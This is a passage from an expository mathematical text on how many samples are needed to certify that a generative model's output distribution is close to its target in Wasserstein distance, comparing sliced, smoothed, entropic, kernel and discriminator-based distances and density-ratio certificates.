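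A similar result holds for distributions within a small distance η of an s-dimensional set. The error falls like n^(−1/s) until n is about (3η)^(−s), whatever the number of coordinates. This bound describes how the error changes with n, but its constant is at least 54 and the largest possible distance is 1, so for s = 10 it is vacuous until n reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Fast convergence at small n doesn't guarantee fast convergence at larger n. Weed and Bach show that for almost any schedule of gradually slowing rates, some distribution converges on that schedule, up to constant factors. Extrapolating from the errors measured at 1,000 and 10,000 samples therefore can't certify the error at a billion.

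### Measuring the dimension of image data

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator is perhaps the most popular way to measure intrinsic dimension, according to Block and colleagues. It relies on how volume grows with radius. If a point is drawn uniformly from an s-dimensional ball of radius R, and r is its distance from the centre, then log(R/r) averages 1/s. The estimator averages such logarithms over the nearest neighbours of each data point and takes the reciprocal of the result.

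Block and colleagues instead use the convergence rate of W1 itself. They split the data into two batches of size n, which are a distance w apart in W1, and two of size αn, which are a distance v apart. The estimate is

$$\hat s=\frac{\log\alpha}{\log(w/v)}$$

If quadrupling the batch size lowers the distance from 0.40 to 0.35, the estimated dimension is 10.4. If the distance falls only to 0.36, the estimate is 13.2. At ε = 0.1, this difference of 2.8 in the exponent multiplies the required number of samples by about 600.

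Block and colleagues prove that the estimate comes within a chosen factor of the true dimension given enough samples, but the number required is exponential in s. It includes a term τ^(−s), where τ is the reach of the set, roughly the largest distance at which the set still looks flat. With τ = 0.1 and s = 10, this term is 10¹⁰. The problem appears with images of the digit 7 from MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With batches of 32 to 2,048 images, ordinary distances did not yet follow the expected straight line on a log-log plot. Distances along chains of neighbouring images gave a much straighter line, but the certificate uses ordinary distances.

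Given enough samples, any noise that thickens the surface pushes a consistent estimator up to the full number of coordinates. With a realistic number of samples, estimates can also be far too low. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) tested DANCo, a method that combines distances and angles between neighbours and does well on clean benchmarks. It returned 22.8 for an artificial 70-dimensional distribution because the data vectors varied in overall size, as image vectors also do when contrast differs. Correcting how the method compares angles raised the estimate to 66.7.

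Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of images have risen as methods have changed. Huang and colleagues credit Pope and colleagues (2021) with linking lower intrinsic dimension in image datasets to a need for fewer training samples. Newer methods estimate the dimension from a trained diffusion model. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) discusses one called FLIPD. If data fill s of d dimensions, Gaussian noise of width σ spreads their mass over the other d − s directions, so the density near the data is proportional to σ^(−(d−s)). We can therefore find s from how fast the density falls as σ grows. An earlier proof that FLIPD is correct assumed that the data lie on flat surfaces, an assumption Leung and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

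*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a related method that uses the score, the gradient of the log density. That method estimates an intrinsic dimension of 66 for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. According to the paper, earlier maximum-likelihood estimates for image datasets were far too low.

The table converts these values into sample counts, using the volume bound for a uniform distribution on a cube with the stated intrinsic dimension. With fewer samples, the plug-in distance exceeds ε even for a perfect model.

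| Intrinsic dimension | Source | Needed for ε = 10% of the diameter | Needed for ε = 20% of the diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | DANCo's low reading | 2 × 10⁹ | 260 |
| 66 | MNIST digit 1 | 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |
| 70 | True value behind the low reading | 4 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 152 | MNIST digit 9 | 2 × 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10¹³ |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because handwritten digits don't fill a cube evenly. But MNIST has only about 7,000 images of each digit, which is very unlikely to be enough to certify a 10 percent bound if the newer estimates are right. A 20 percent bound is not very informative, since a model that always returns the centre of the cube is within 29 percent of the uniform distribution. If the dimension is 70 but is estimated as 23, the number of samples needed for a 10 percent bound looks 10¹⁸ times smaller than it is. The distance between two batches of real data is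 a safer guide than any of these estimates.

*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) compares diffusion models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic images with either 10 or 100 intrinsic dimensions and the same number of pixels. The models trained on 10-dimensional data consistently scored better on FID, which compares generated and real images through the features of a neural network. This supports the idea that intrinsic dimension affects how well models learn more than pixel count does, though a better FID doesn't certify a small W1.

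### Tight clusters

For an identity or two-sample test, clusters reduce the cost further. Do Ba and colleagues assume that k clusters of diameter ε/2 contain all the outputs of both Q and P, and that we know their centres. Their test replaces each sample by the nearest centre and compares the cluster masses. Moving mass within clusters costs at most ε/2, so if W1(Q,P) ≥ ε, at least a fraction ε/(2D) of the mass must be in the wrong cluster. Detecting that takes about

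$$k^{2/3}\Big(\frac D\varepsilon\Big)^4$$

samples, up to logarithms. In their setting, distances add up over the coordinates, so the unit cube has diameter D = d and the cost is polynomial in the dimension.

The fourth power comes from the discrete test available in 2009. With the newer two-sample test from the last section, the required number of samples falls to the larger of k^(2/3)(D/ε)^(4/3) and √k(D/ε)². For 1,000 clusters and ε = D/10, that is about 3,000 samples instead of a million, again ignoring constants.

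This assumption affects whether a bad model can pass, unlike low intrinsic dimension in the one-sided certificate. If a model produces outputs far from every cluster, assigning them to the nearest centre hides the error, but samples can reveal such outputs. When the centres are unknown, Do Ba and colleagues find them with an algorithm by Noga Alon and colleagues. It takes about kD/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, and either finds centres that account for nearly all the mass or reports that the distribution doesn't fit into k clusters. It may miss at most ε/(4D) of the mass, which adds at most ε/4 to W1. The clusters must then have diameter ε/4 instead of ε/2.

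We can also check known centres directly. If 3,000 fresh model samples all fall inside the clusters, we have 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the model's mass lies outside them. That mass can add at most 0.001D to the distance, which we can include in the certificate.

The clusters have to be small on the scale of ε. If they are ten times too wide, covering each one may take 10^d smaller clusters, and the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with d. A dataset with ten object classes doesn't count as ten clusters if the images within a class differ by more than ε/2.

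### Smooth densities

Smoothness offers a different saving. If the density of Q varies slowly, nearby samples carry information about the space between them, and we can replace the empirical distribution with a smoothed estimate. As we saw in the section on estimation, the best achievable W1 error for densities with β bounded derivatives is of order

$$n^{-(1+\beta)/(d+2\beta)}$$

*Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* (Niles-Weed and Berthet, 2019) proves that the same rate holds for W2 and other Wasserstein distances in three or more dimensions when the density stays above a positive constant.

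The exponent follows from the nested grids. Suppose we estimate the density down to cells of width w and ignore finer variation. Sampling error in the smallest cells contributes about w^(1−d/2)/√n. The ignored variation has relative size w^β and moves mass a distance of about w, so it contributes w^(1+β). These contributions are equal when w = n^(−1/(d+2β)), which gives the rate above. The empirical distribution still converges at the rate n^(−1/d) however smooth the density is, because it consists of n separate points.

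The table shows the number of samples this rate implies for ε = 0.1. It ignores constants, including those that depend on d.

| d | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 320 | 250 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 2,200 |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 5,600 |
| 3,072 | 10^3,072 | 10^1,537 | 9,900 |

With β = d/2, the exponent never exceeds 4, so the exponential growth disappears from the rate. But for a small colour image, β = d/2 means 1,536 bounded derivatives, and the unspecified constants may still be enormous. One derivative only roughly halves the exponent.

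For W2, the saving also shrinks if the density can reach zero. In ten dimensions with β = 1, the required number of samples is then at least about 2 × 10⁷ instead of 10⁶. Even for an extremely smooth density, the W2 error can't fall faster than n^(−1/4), because the density may consist of separate regions with nothing between them. An error in the mass of each region then contributes to W2 in proportion to its square root, as in the earlier two-point example.

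The objection about defective models applies fully here. Let P be uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, which is as smooth as a density can be. Suppose a model memorises ten million random points of the cube and returns one of them at random each time. Its W1 distance from P is at least 0.16, by the volume bound. But 2,200 samples from the model have a 78 percent chance of containing no repeats, and in that case they have the same distribution as samples from P. A procedure that relied on the β = d/2 rate and usually passed a perfect model would usually pass this one too.

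Niles-Weed and Berthet have an estimator that adapts to an unknown β, with an error bound larger by a logarithmic factor than if β were known. It improves the estimate when Q is smooth, but it doesn't provide the evidence of smoothness that a certificate needs. The example shows that a few thousand samples can't provide that evidence either, so smoothness can support a certificate only if the model's design guarantees a smooth density with known bounds. Assuming a smooth density also conflicts with low intrinsic dimension, since a distribution on a lower-dimensional surface has no density on the full cube.

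### Differences confined to a few directions

Two distributions can each have full dimension but differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. Niles-Weed and Rigollet formalise this as the spiked transport model, in which an output from Q has the form X + Z and an output from P has the form Y + Z. X and Y lie in the same unknown k-dimensional subspace. Z is orthogonal to that subspace, independent of X and Y, and has the same distribution in both cases.

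Their estimator projects both samples onto every possible k-dimensional subspace, computes the Wasserstein distance in each, and takes the largest. If both distributions have sufficiently light tails, the error for W1 with k ≥ 3 is at most a constant times

$$n^{-1/k}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

The first term is the usual rate in k dimensions. The second comes from searching for the right subspace, and it grows only polynomially in d. For d = 3,072, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes about 4.7 million samples, with constants set to 1. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that an error of order √(d/n) is unavoidable even when k = 1.

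The search may be infeasible. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that any algorithm that sees the data only through approximate averages of functions it chooses must make exponentially many queries in d, and that each average must be as accurate as one from exponentially many samples. Many standard statistical methods work this way. The result doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm, but they conjecture that none avoids the exponential dependence on d.

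The assumption is an even bigger obstacle for certification. Projection never increases a distance, so the largest projected distance is at most W1(Q,P). A large value proves that a model is bad, but a small value proves closeness only if Q and P don't differ outside the k directions. Niles-Weed and Rigollet allow Z to differ between Q and P, and bound the resulting error by the distance between its two versions. Certifying that this distance is small is the original problem in d − k dimensions instead of d.

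The model's construction can sometimes provide the missing guarantee. Suppose an engineer changes how a simulator draws three of its coordinates, and the other coordinates are independent of those three and come from unchanged code. The old and new output distributions then differ only in those three coordinates, so a three-dimensional certificate covers the whole output without a search for the right subspace. A neural network trained from scratch gives no such guarantee, because its errors can lie in any direction.

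## Weaker distances that need fewer samples

We can measure closeness with a weaker distance than W1 instead of assuming structure in the outputs. Several such distances are popular in machine learning because we can estimate them from n samples with an error of order 1/√n in any dimension. But showing that one of them is small proves less than showing that W1 is small. To draw a conclusion about W1, we need an inequality that bounds it in terms of the weaker distance, and the number of samples required is then exponential in the dimension again.

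### What a smaller class of functions misses

By duality, W1 is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's mean under Q and its mean under P. For any sample, some 1-Lipschitz function fits the sample's noise, such as the distance to the nearest sample point in the volume argument. Replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions with another class gives another integral probability metric, and a class of smoother functions is less able to fit noise.

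Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, work out the rates for distances defined by functions with s derivatives of limited size. If we assume no smoothness of Q, the best possible error in learning it is of order n^(−s/d) for s below d/2 and n^(−1/2) for s above d/2. In ten dimensions, six derivatives are enough for the n^(−1/2) rate.

Smooth functions are poor at detecting fine detail, however. Suppose P is uniform and the density of Q has waves of wavelength w. Mass has to travel a distance of order w to flatten the waves, so W1 is proportional to w. A function with s bounded derivatives can oscillate at that wavelength only with amplitude of order w^s, so the smooth distance is also of order w^s (ignoring the edges of the cube). With s = 6, making the waves ten times shorter divides W1 by ten and the smooth distance by a million.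 Detecting a difference a million times smaller takes 10¹² times as many samples.

Vayer and Gribonval (2021), in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning*, show a general limit on converting a bound on a weaker distance ρ into a bound on W1. Suppose that W1 ≤ C·ρ^δ for all distributions on a ball, and apply this to a distribution Q with a density and its empirical distribution Qₙ. W1(Q, Qₙ) is at least of order n^(−1/d), while ρ(Q, Qₙ) is of order 1/√n, so δ can't exceed 2/d. They state the result for kernel distances, but the argument uses only the 1/√n rate. Certifying W1 ≤ ε this way therefore requires ρ to be at most of order ε^(d/2), and measuring ρ that accurately takes about (1/ε)^d samples, as many as learning Q.

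For plug-in estimates, we don't need the rates. The inequality holds for every pair of distributions, including Qₙ and P, so the bound C·ρ(Qₙ,P)^δ is at least W1(Qₙ,P). A perfect model of the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube therefore fails at ε = 0.1 with fewer than 1.5 billion samples, whichever weaker distance we use.

### Sliced distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance SW1 is the average, over all directions, of W1 between the two distributions' projections onto a line. Computing W1 in one dimension takes little more than sorting the samples. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (Noroozi, 2026) puts the computing time for SW1 at order n log n, compared with n³ log n at best for W1.

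If the outputs lie in a ball of radius R, every projection lies in an interval of length 2R. The one-dimensional bound from the section on convergence then shows that the average sampling error is at most R/√n in each direction, so the same bound holds for SW1.

Projection never increases a distance, so SW1 ≤ W1. When Q is a shifted copy of P, Noroozi shows that SW1 is exactly half of W1 in three dimensions. From his formula, it is about 26 percent of W1 in ten dimensions and 1.4 percent for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, so the ratio W1/SW1 grows only like √d. The ratio can be far larger for thin distributions. In *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* (2025), Carlier, Figalli and colleagues compare a Gaussian on a line in the plane with the same Gaussian after adding noise of size η across the line. In most projections, the spread along the line hides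 the noise. When η falls from 0.1 to 0.01, W1 falls from 0.080 to 0.0080, while SW1 falls from 0.008 to 0.00014.

In his doctoral thesis, Nicolas Bonnotte bounded W1 on a ball by a constant times SW1 to the power 1/(d+1), and researchers long thought this exponent optimal. Carlier and colleagues improved it slightly:

$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;c_d\,R^{(d-1)/d}\;SW_1(Q,P)^{1/d}$$

Their proof blurs the distributions to limit how fine the detail can be:

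1. Blur Q and P by spreading each point over a ball of radius r. No mass moves farther than r, so W1 changes by at most 2r.
2. Take the 1-Lipschitz function that shows the largest difference between the blurred distributions. A blurred version of it is an average, over all directions, of functions that each vary in one direction only.
3. These one-directional functions can be steep, with slopes up to a constant times (R/r)^(d−1). Each one shows a difference of at most its slope times W1 between the projections, so together they show at most a constant times (R/r)^(d−1)·SW1.
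4. Choose r so that the errors from steps 1 and 3 are about equal, which gives the inequality.

The exponent 1/d is the best possible. Carlier and colleagues construct pairs of distributions with W1 of order ε and SW1 of order only ε^d. They thicken a flat disc by about ε, and the change shows up only in projections onto directions within an angle of about ε of the disc's axis. These make up roughly ε^(d−1) of all directions, so an estimate of SW1 from random directions may also miss them. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, hitting one would take on the order of a billion random directions.

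We can now convert a sliced distance into a certificate for W1. Take ten dimensions and let ε be a tenth of the ball's diameter, so ε = R/5. The inequality guarantees W1 ≤ ε only if

$$SW_1\;\le\;R\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{c_d R}\right)^{d}$$

Carlier and colleagues give no value for c_d, but Noroozi's result on shifts shows that it can't be very small. Two point masses at opposite ends of the ball have W1 = 2R and SW1 = 0.52R, so c₁₀ is at least 2.1. The sliced distance must therefore be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹·R. Even for a perfect model, the plug-in sliced distance contains sampling error, which we can only bound by R/√n. Bringing that bound below the threshold takes

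$$n\;\ge\;\left(\frac{c_d R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2d}$$

samples, or about 4 × 10²⁰. The table repeats the calculation in other dimensions for a cube inside the ball. The middle column gives the number of samples that Fournier's constants guarantee to be enough when we use W1 directly.

| d | Enough through W1 directly | Through SW1, with the smallest c_d that Noroozi's result allows |
|---|---|---|
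| 3 | 51,000 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10⁴⁰ |

Going through the sliced distance roughly squares the number of samples needed. A better test statistic wouldn't change the exponent, since *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* gives n^(−1/2) as the minimax rate for the smallest sliced distance that a test can detect.

The max-sliced distance takes the largest W1 over all directions instead of the average, so a large difference along one direction is enough to make it large. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Boedihardjo, 2024) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on its sampling error. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (Wang, 2026) quotes a simpler upper bound proportional to d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich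 Götze bounded W1 by a constant times the max-sliced distance to the power 2/(d+2), an exponent close to the limit of 2/d.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, prove that this exponent can't be improved either. They replace the single thickened disc with many thin discs that face in well-separated directions, because the maximum would include the projection onto a single disc's axis. Any one projection lines up with only a few discs, which hold a tiny share of the mass. Certification through the max-sliced distance therefore takes about (1/ε)^(d+2) samples.

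Carlier and colleagues show that projecting onto k-dimensional planes instead of lines raises the exponent in the inequality to 1/(d−k+1). But the sampling error then falls only like n^(−1/k) for k ≥ 3, so this approach needs about (1/ε)^(k(d−k+1)) samples. In ten dimensions, the exponent of 1/ε is 20 for lines, 30 for five-dimensional projections and 18 for nine-dimensional ones, compared with 10 for using W1 directly.

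Targets with few possible outputs are an exception. If P is supported on N points and the optimal transport plan sends every model output to its nearest target point, Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that W1 is at most a constant times √d·N·SW1. This reduces the number of samples needed to order dN²(R/ε)². But the condition holds only if the model puts exactly the right mass around every target point, which a defective model may not do. We also don't need to bound W1 through SW1 for such targets, because the plug-in estimate of W1 already converges at the rate n^(−1/2).

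### Adding noise to both distributions

Gaussian smoothing removes fine detail directly. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both distributions, and compute W1 between the results. *Gaussian-Smooth Optimal Transport* (2020) shows that this smoothed distance never increases as σ grows, and that it tends to W1 as σ tends to 0. The noise moves each output by at most σ√d on average, and it affects both distributions, so

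$$W_1^{(\sigma)}(Q,P)\;\le\;W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;W_1^{(\sigma)}(Q,P)+2\sigma\sqrt d$$

For fixed σ and light enough tails, the sampling error of the smoothed distance is of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension. However, Larsson, Park and Wiesel (2025) note in *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* that the constant in the known bounds grows like σ^(−d/2). The noise turns each sample into a cloud of width σ, and covering the cube requires on the order of σ^(−d) clouds. *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (2025) gives a bound that depends explicitly on the peak height of the Gaussian density, (2πσ²)^(−d/2).

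For a certificate, σ has to be small. If noise can account for at most half of ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions, σ can be at most 0.0079. Then σ^(−d/2) is about 3 × 10¹⁰, and, ignoring other constants, the error σ^(−d/2)/√n falls below 0.05 only at around 4 × 10²³ samples. Sharper constants could reduce this number, but not below 1.5 billion for the uniform target, because the inequality above also holds between Qₙ and P.

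The correction of 2σ√d is a worst case. *Asymptotics of smoothed Wasserstein distances in the small noise regime* (2022) shows that, for distributions on finitely many points, smoothing with small enough noise changes W2 by an exponentially small amount when the optimal transport plan is unique and matches the points one to one. To use this in a certificate, we would have to know the optimal plan between P and Q, but Q is unknown.

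### Entropic transport

Entropic transport adds a penalty to the transport problem:

$$OT_\lambda(Q,P)=\min_\gamma\Big(\int\|x-y\|\,d\gamma(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,Q\otimes P)\Big)$$

Here Q⊗P pairs outputs of Q and P independently. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The penalty favours plans that spread mass widely. In 2013 Marco Cuturi showed that the Sinkhorn algorithm solves the penalised problem quickly.

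Since the penalty is never negative, OT_λ is at least W1. But it is also positive when Q = P. The Sinkhorn divergence, which *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) uses to train models, removes this bias:

$$S_\lambda(Q,P)=OT_\lambda(Q,P)-\tfrac12 OT_\lambda(Q,Q)-\tfrac12 OT_\lambda(P,P)$$

To bound W1, we have to add the subtracted terms back, so we need to know how large they can be. Divide the cube into cells of diameter r, and pair each output with an independent output from the same cell. The average travel is at most r. The KL term is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, d·ln(√d/r). With r = λd, this gives

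$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;S_\lambda(Q,P)+\lambda d\Big(1+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt d}\Big)$$

up to rounding the number of cells. In ten dimensions, keeping the correction below 0.05 requires λ of about 0.0007.

*Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) proves that the sampling error of S_λ is of order 1/√n, with a constant that grows as λ shrinks. According to *Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport* (2023), early bounds on entropic transport grew exponentially in 1/λ, and later ones grow polynomially. Chewi and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on d but is exponential in 1/λ. At λ = 0.0007, a factor such as exp(D/λ), where D is the cube's diameter, is around 10^1,960. The polynomial bounds are better here, but their degree must grow with d, because this inequality applies to Qₙ too, and the uniform target again needs at least 1.5 billion samples.

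If λ is large instead, the penalty forces independent pairing, and S_λ becomes the average distance between an output of Q and one of P, minus half the average distance within each distribution. This is half the square of a kernel distance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel κ(x,y) is a measure of similarity between outputs, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/2h²) with width h. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the two distributions:

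$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P)=\mathbb E\,\kappa(x,x')+\mathbb E\,\kappa(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,\kappa(x,y)$$

where x and x′ are independent outputs of Q, and y and y′ of P. It is also an integral probability metric, whose functions are certain combinations of κ(x,·). The image score KID, covered later, is the square of an MMD.

If κ(x,x) is at most K, the average MMD between Qₙ and Q is at most √(2K/n) in any dimension. With a Gaussian kernel, K = 1, so the average is at most 0.01 with 20,000 samples. Vayer and Gribonval also show that the MMD with this kernel is at most W1/h, so a large MMD proves that W1 is large.

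In the other direction, an example on a line shows that no power of the MMD bounds W1. Let P put half its mass at r and half at 3r, and let Q put 1/8 at 0, 3/4 at 2r and 1/8 at 4r. All the mass must move a distance r, so W1 = r. P and Q have the same mean, variance and third moment. When r is small compared with h, the Gaussian kernel is nearly a low-degree polynomial over these points, so these matching moments cancel, leaving an MMD of about 1.3·(r/h)⁴. Halving r therefore halves W1 but divides the MMD by about 16.

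With m + 1 points and binomial weights, the MMD falls like r^m as r → 0 while W1 falls only like r, so an inequality W1 ≤ C·MMD^δ would require δ ≤ 1/m. Because m can be arbitrarily large, no positive δ works. Vayer and Gribonval prove the same for every infinitely smooth kernel that depends only on x − y. The inequality can hold with a positive δ for rougher kernels, but for any bounded kernel δ still cannot exceed 2/d.

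A bound on MMD does give a bound on W1 when the densities are smooth enough. If the outputs are bounded, both distributions have densities, and the difference between the densities is smooth enough relative to the kernel, then Vayer and Gribonval's bounds give W1 at most of order √MMD. About 1/ε⁴ samples are then enough, apart from constants that depend on d and the densities. For the commonly used Matérn kernels, whose smoothness is set by a parameter ν > 0, "smooth enough" means ν + d/2 derivatives, which is more than 1,536 for a small colour image. As in the last section, samples can't confirm such an assumption, so it has to come from the model's design.

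### Neural-network discriminators

Generative adversarial networks use a class of neural networks, called discriminators, in place of all 1-Lipschitz functions. The resulting distance is the largest difference between a discriminator's mean output under the target and under the model, over all discriminators in the class.

In 2017 Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Yingyu Liang, Tengyu Ma and Yi Zhang showed that such a class can fail to distinguish the target from a distribution on a modest number of points. For example, if 1-Lipschitz networks share one architecture and have a million weights of 16 bits each, there are at most 2^16,000,000 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the networks, there is a set of 55 billion target samples on which every network's average output is within 1 percent of the diameter D of its average over the target. If the target is uniform on the 3,072-dimensional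 cube and a model draws uniformly from those samples, the networks show a difference of at most 0.55, but the volume bound puts W1 at 13.3 or more. The number of points needed for such a close match grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

Bai, Ma and Risteski replied in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) that the discriminators need not detect every bad distribution, only those that the generator can produce. For Gaussians with bounded means and well-conditioned covariances, networks with one layer determine W1 up to a factor of order √d. For generators that are invertible neural networks, the argument is:

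1. An invertible network has a density that we can write down, and a slightly deeper network can compute its logarithm.
2. Let the discriminators include log q − log p for any two densities q and p in the generator family. The difference in mean that this function shows is KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q).
3. For these generators, a transport inequality bounds W1² by a constant times KL. A small discriminator distance therefore implies a small W1.
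4. The class has limited complexity, so a number of samples polynomial in the dimension and the network size is enough to estimate the distance.

Bai, Ma and Risteski extend the result to generators with fewer latent than output coordinates. This avoids the need for exponentially many samples, but the proof requires the target to belong to the same family as the model. We can design the model so that Q belongs to the family, but we can't guarantee that a distribution of photographs does. They interpret their results, together with earlier experiments, as a sign that invertible networks can't generate real data exactly. Certifying a model would also require finding the best discriminator in the class. Training may stop at a worse one, which underestimates the distance and can lead us to certify a bad model.

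The restriction to special generators seems hard to remove. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a certain type of pseudorandom generator exists, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. It shows that for many natural continuous targets, some generator networks of constant depth and polynomial size produce distributions that are far from the target in W1, but no Lipschitz discriminator network of polynomial size can detect this. These generators don't memorise a list of points, and more samples don't help because the result concerns the true distributions.

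### Refuting is cheaper than certifying

Most of these distances are at most W1, up to a known constant, so a large value refutes a claim of closeness even though a small one can't prove it. The simplest refutation uses a single function. Fix a 1-Lipschitz function f whose values span a range of at most B, and suppose we know its mean under P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$W_1(Q,P)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_P f-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)-B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

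Iyer and Venkatraman (2025), in *Convergence of empirical measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-\alpha,p}$*, recall that the mean squared error of such a sample mean is exactly Var(f)/n in any dimension. If P is known only through data, the mean of f over the data replaces 𝔼_P f, and the margin must also cover the error in that mean.

The collapsed image model from the section on estimation always returns the same grey image, while its target is uniform noise. Let f be the distance from the grey image. Its mean is 16 under the target and 0 under the model, and its range on the cube is 27.7. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.1. Subtracting this from the difference in means gives a lower bound of 14.9 on W1.

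The lower bounds for tests still hold, because they apply to a procedure that must work for every bad Q without knowing which one it faces. In the earlier example, the target is uniform on a ten-dimensional grid of 60 million points, 0.2 apart, and the model has lost a random half of them. Without knowing which points are missing, any test needs at least 7,400 samples to detect the loss reliably. If we do know, we can let f be 0.2 on the missing points and 0 on the others. This f is 1-Lipschitz and has mean 0.1 under P. If 59 fresh samples all have f = 0, we have 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of the model's mass is on the missing points. The mean of f under Q is then at most 0.01, so W1 is at least 0.09.

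The function f is hard to find. Duality guarantees that every bad model has such a witness function, but different models need different functions. The grid example has about 2^60,000,000 possible halves. Counting repeated samples can reveal the loss, but it doesn't directly give a function for the inequality above.

We can split the samples, search for f on one part and evaluate it on the other. The search can use any method, including training a neural network, because the inequality requires only that f not depend on the samples used to evaluate it. If we can prove only that f is L-Lipschitz, we divide the result by L. Overestimating L weakens the bound but leaves it valid. We can also evaluate M candidates on the same fresh samples if we replace ln(1/δ) by ln(M/δ). At δ = 0.05, testing a million candidates takes less than six times as many samples as testing one. But covering all 1-Lipschitz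 functions on the cube to within ε takes so many candidates that ln M is of order (1/ε)^d.

Failing to find a witness function does not show that a model is close to its target. The generators that Chen and colleagues construct also have witness functions, and anyone who knew one could use held-out samples to refute the model at the usual 1/√n rate. But no Lipschitz ReLU network of polynomial size is such a function, so training discriminators of feasible size would never find one.

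## Guarantees that use the model's density or score

The lower bounds in the earlier sections apply to procedures that access the model only through its samples. Sometimes we also have a density or a score (the gradient of the log density). A normalizing flow gives a formula for the density q of its outputs, and the Boltzmann distribution has a formula for its density p, apart from the constant Z. A diffusion model contains an estimate of its noised target's score. If we can evaluate both q and p, a few thousand samples can be enough for a certificate in any number of dimensions.

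### Certificates from the density ratio

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(x),\qquad \ell(x)=\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

We can estimate it by averaging ℓ over n samples, without looking for a transport plan. A short argument then turns a bound on KL into a bound on W1:

1. For any function g, the mean of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + log 𝔼_P e^g. This is Jensen's inequality applied to the mean of e^(g−ℓ) under Q.
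2. Let f be the 1-Lipschitz function whose mean under Q exceeds its mean under P by W1(Q,P). Put g = λ(f − 𝔼_P f) for some λ > 0, so that the mean of g under Q is λ·W1.
3. Suppose that log 𝔼_P e^g is at most λ²σ²/2, as it would be if f were a Gaussian variable with variance σ². Then W1 ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.
4. The best choice of λ gives

$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

A target satisfies a transport inequality with constant σ² if this holds for every Q. On a space of diameter D, Hoeffding's lemma gives σ = D/2, so W1 is at most D√(KL/2) for any target. For a Gaussian target, σ² is the largest variance in any direction. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) proves that a broad class of unbounded targets satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which implies the condition in step 3. The constant doesn't depend on the dimension, but the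 theorem gives no numerical value for it.

To certify that W1 is below ε, we need KL to be below ε²/(2σ²). If ℓ has standard deviation s under Q, its average over n samples has standard deviation s/√n, so n must be of order s²σ⁴/ε⁴. When Q is close to P, s² is usually about twice the KL. Near the threshold, s² is then about ε²/σ², so n only needs to be of order σ²/ε².

For example, let P be the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let Q be the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by a vector μ. Here σ = 1, W1 is ‖μ‖ and KL is ‖μ‖²/2, so the transport inequality holds with equality. Under Q, ℓ is Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖²/2 and standard deviation ‖μ‖. For ε = 0.1, we pass the model if the average of ℓ is below 0.0025. With 4,330 samples, the probability of passing a model at distance 0.1 or more is at most 5 percent, and so is the probability of failing a model within 0.05. These numbers don't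 depend on d. But by the volume argument, the plug-in distance to this target in ten dimensions stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 1.5 × 10¹³, even for a perfect model.

### What the density ratio can miss

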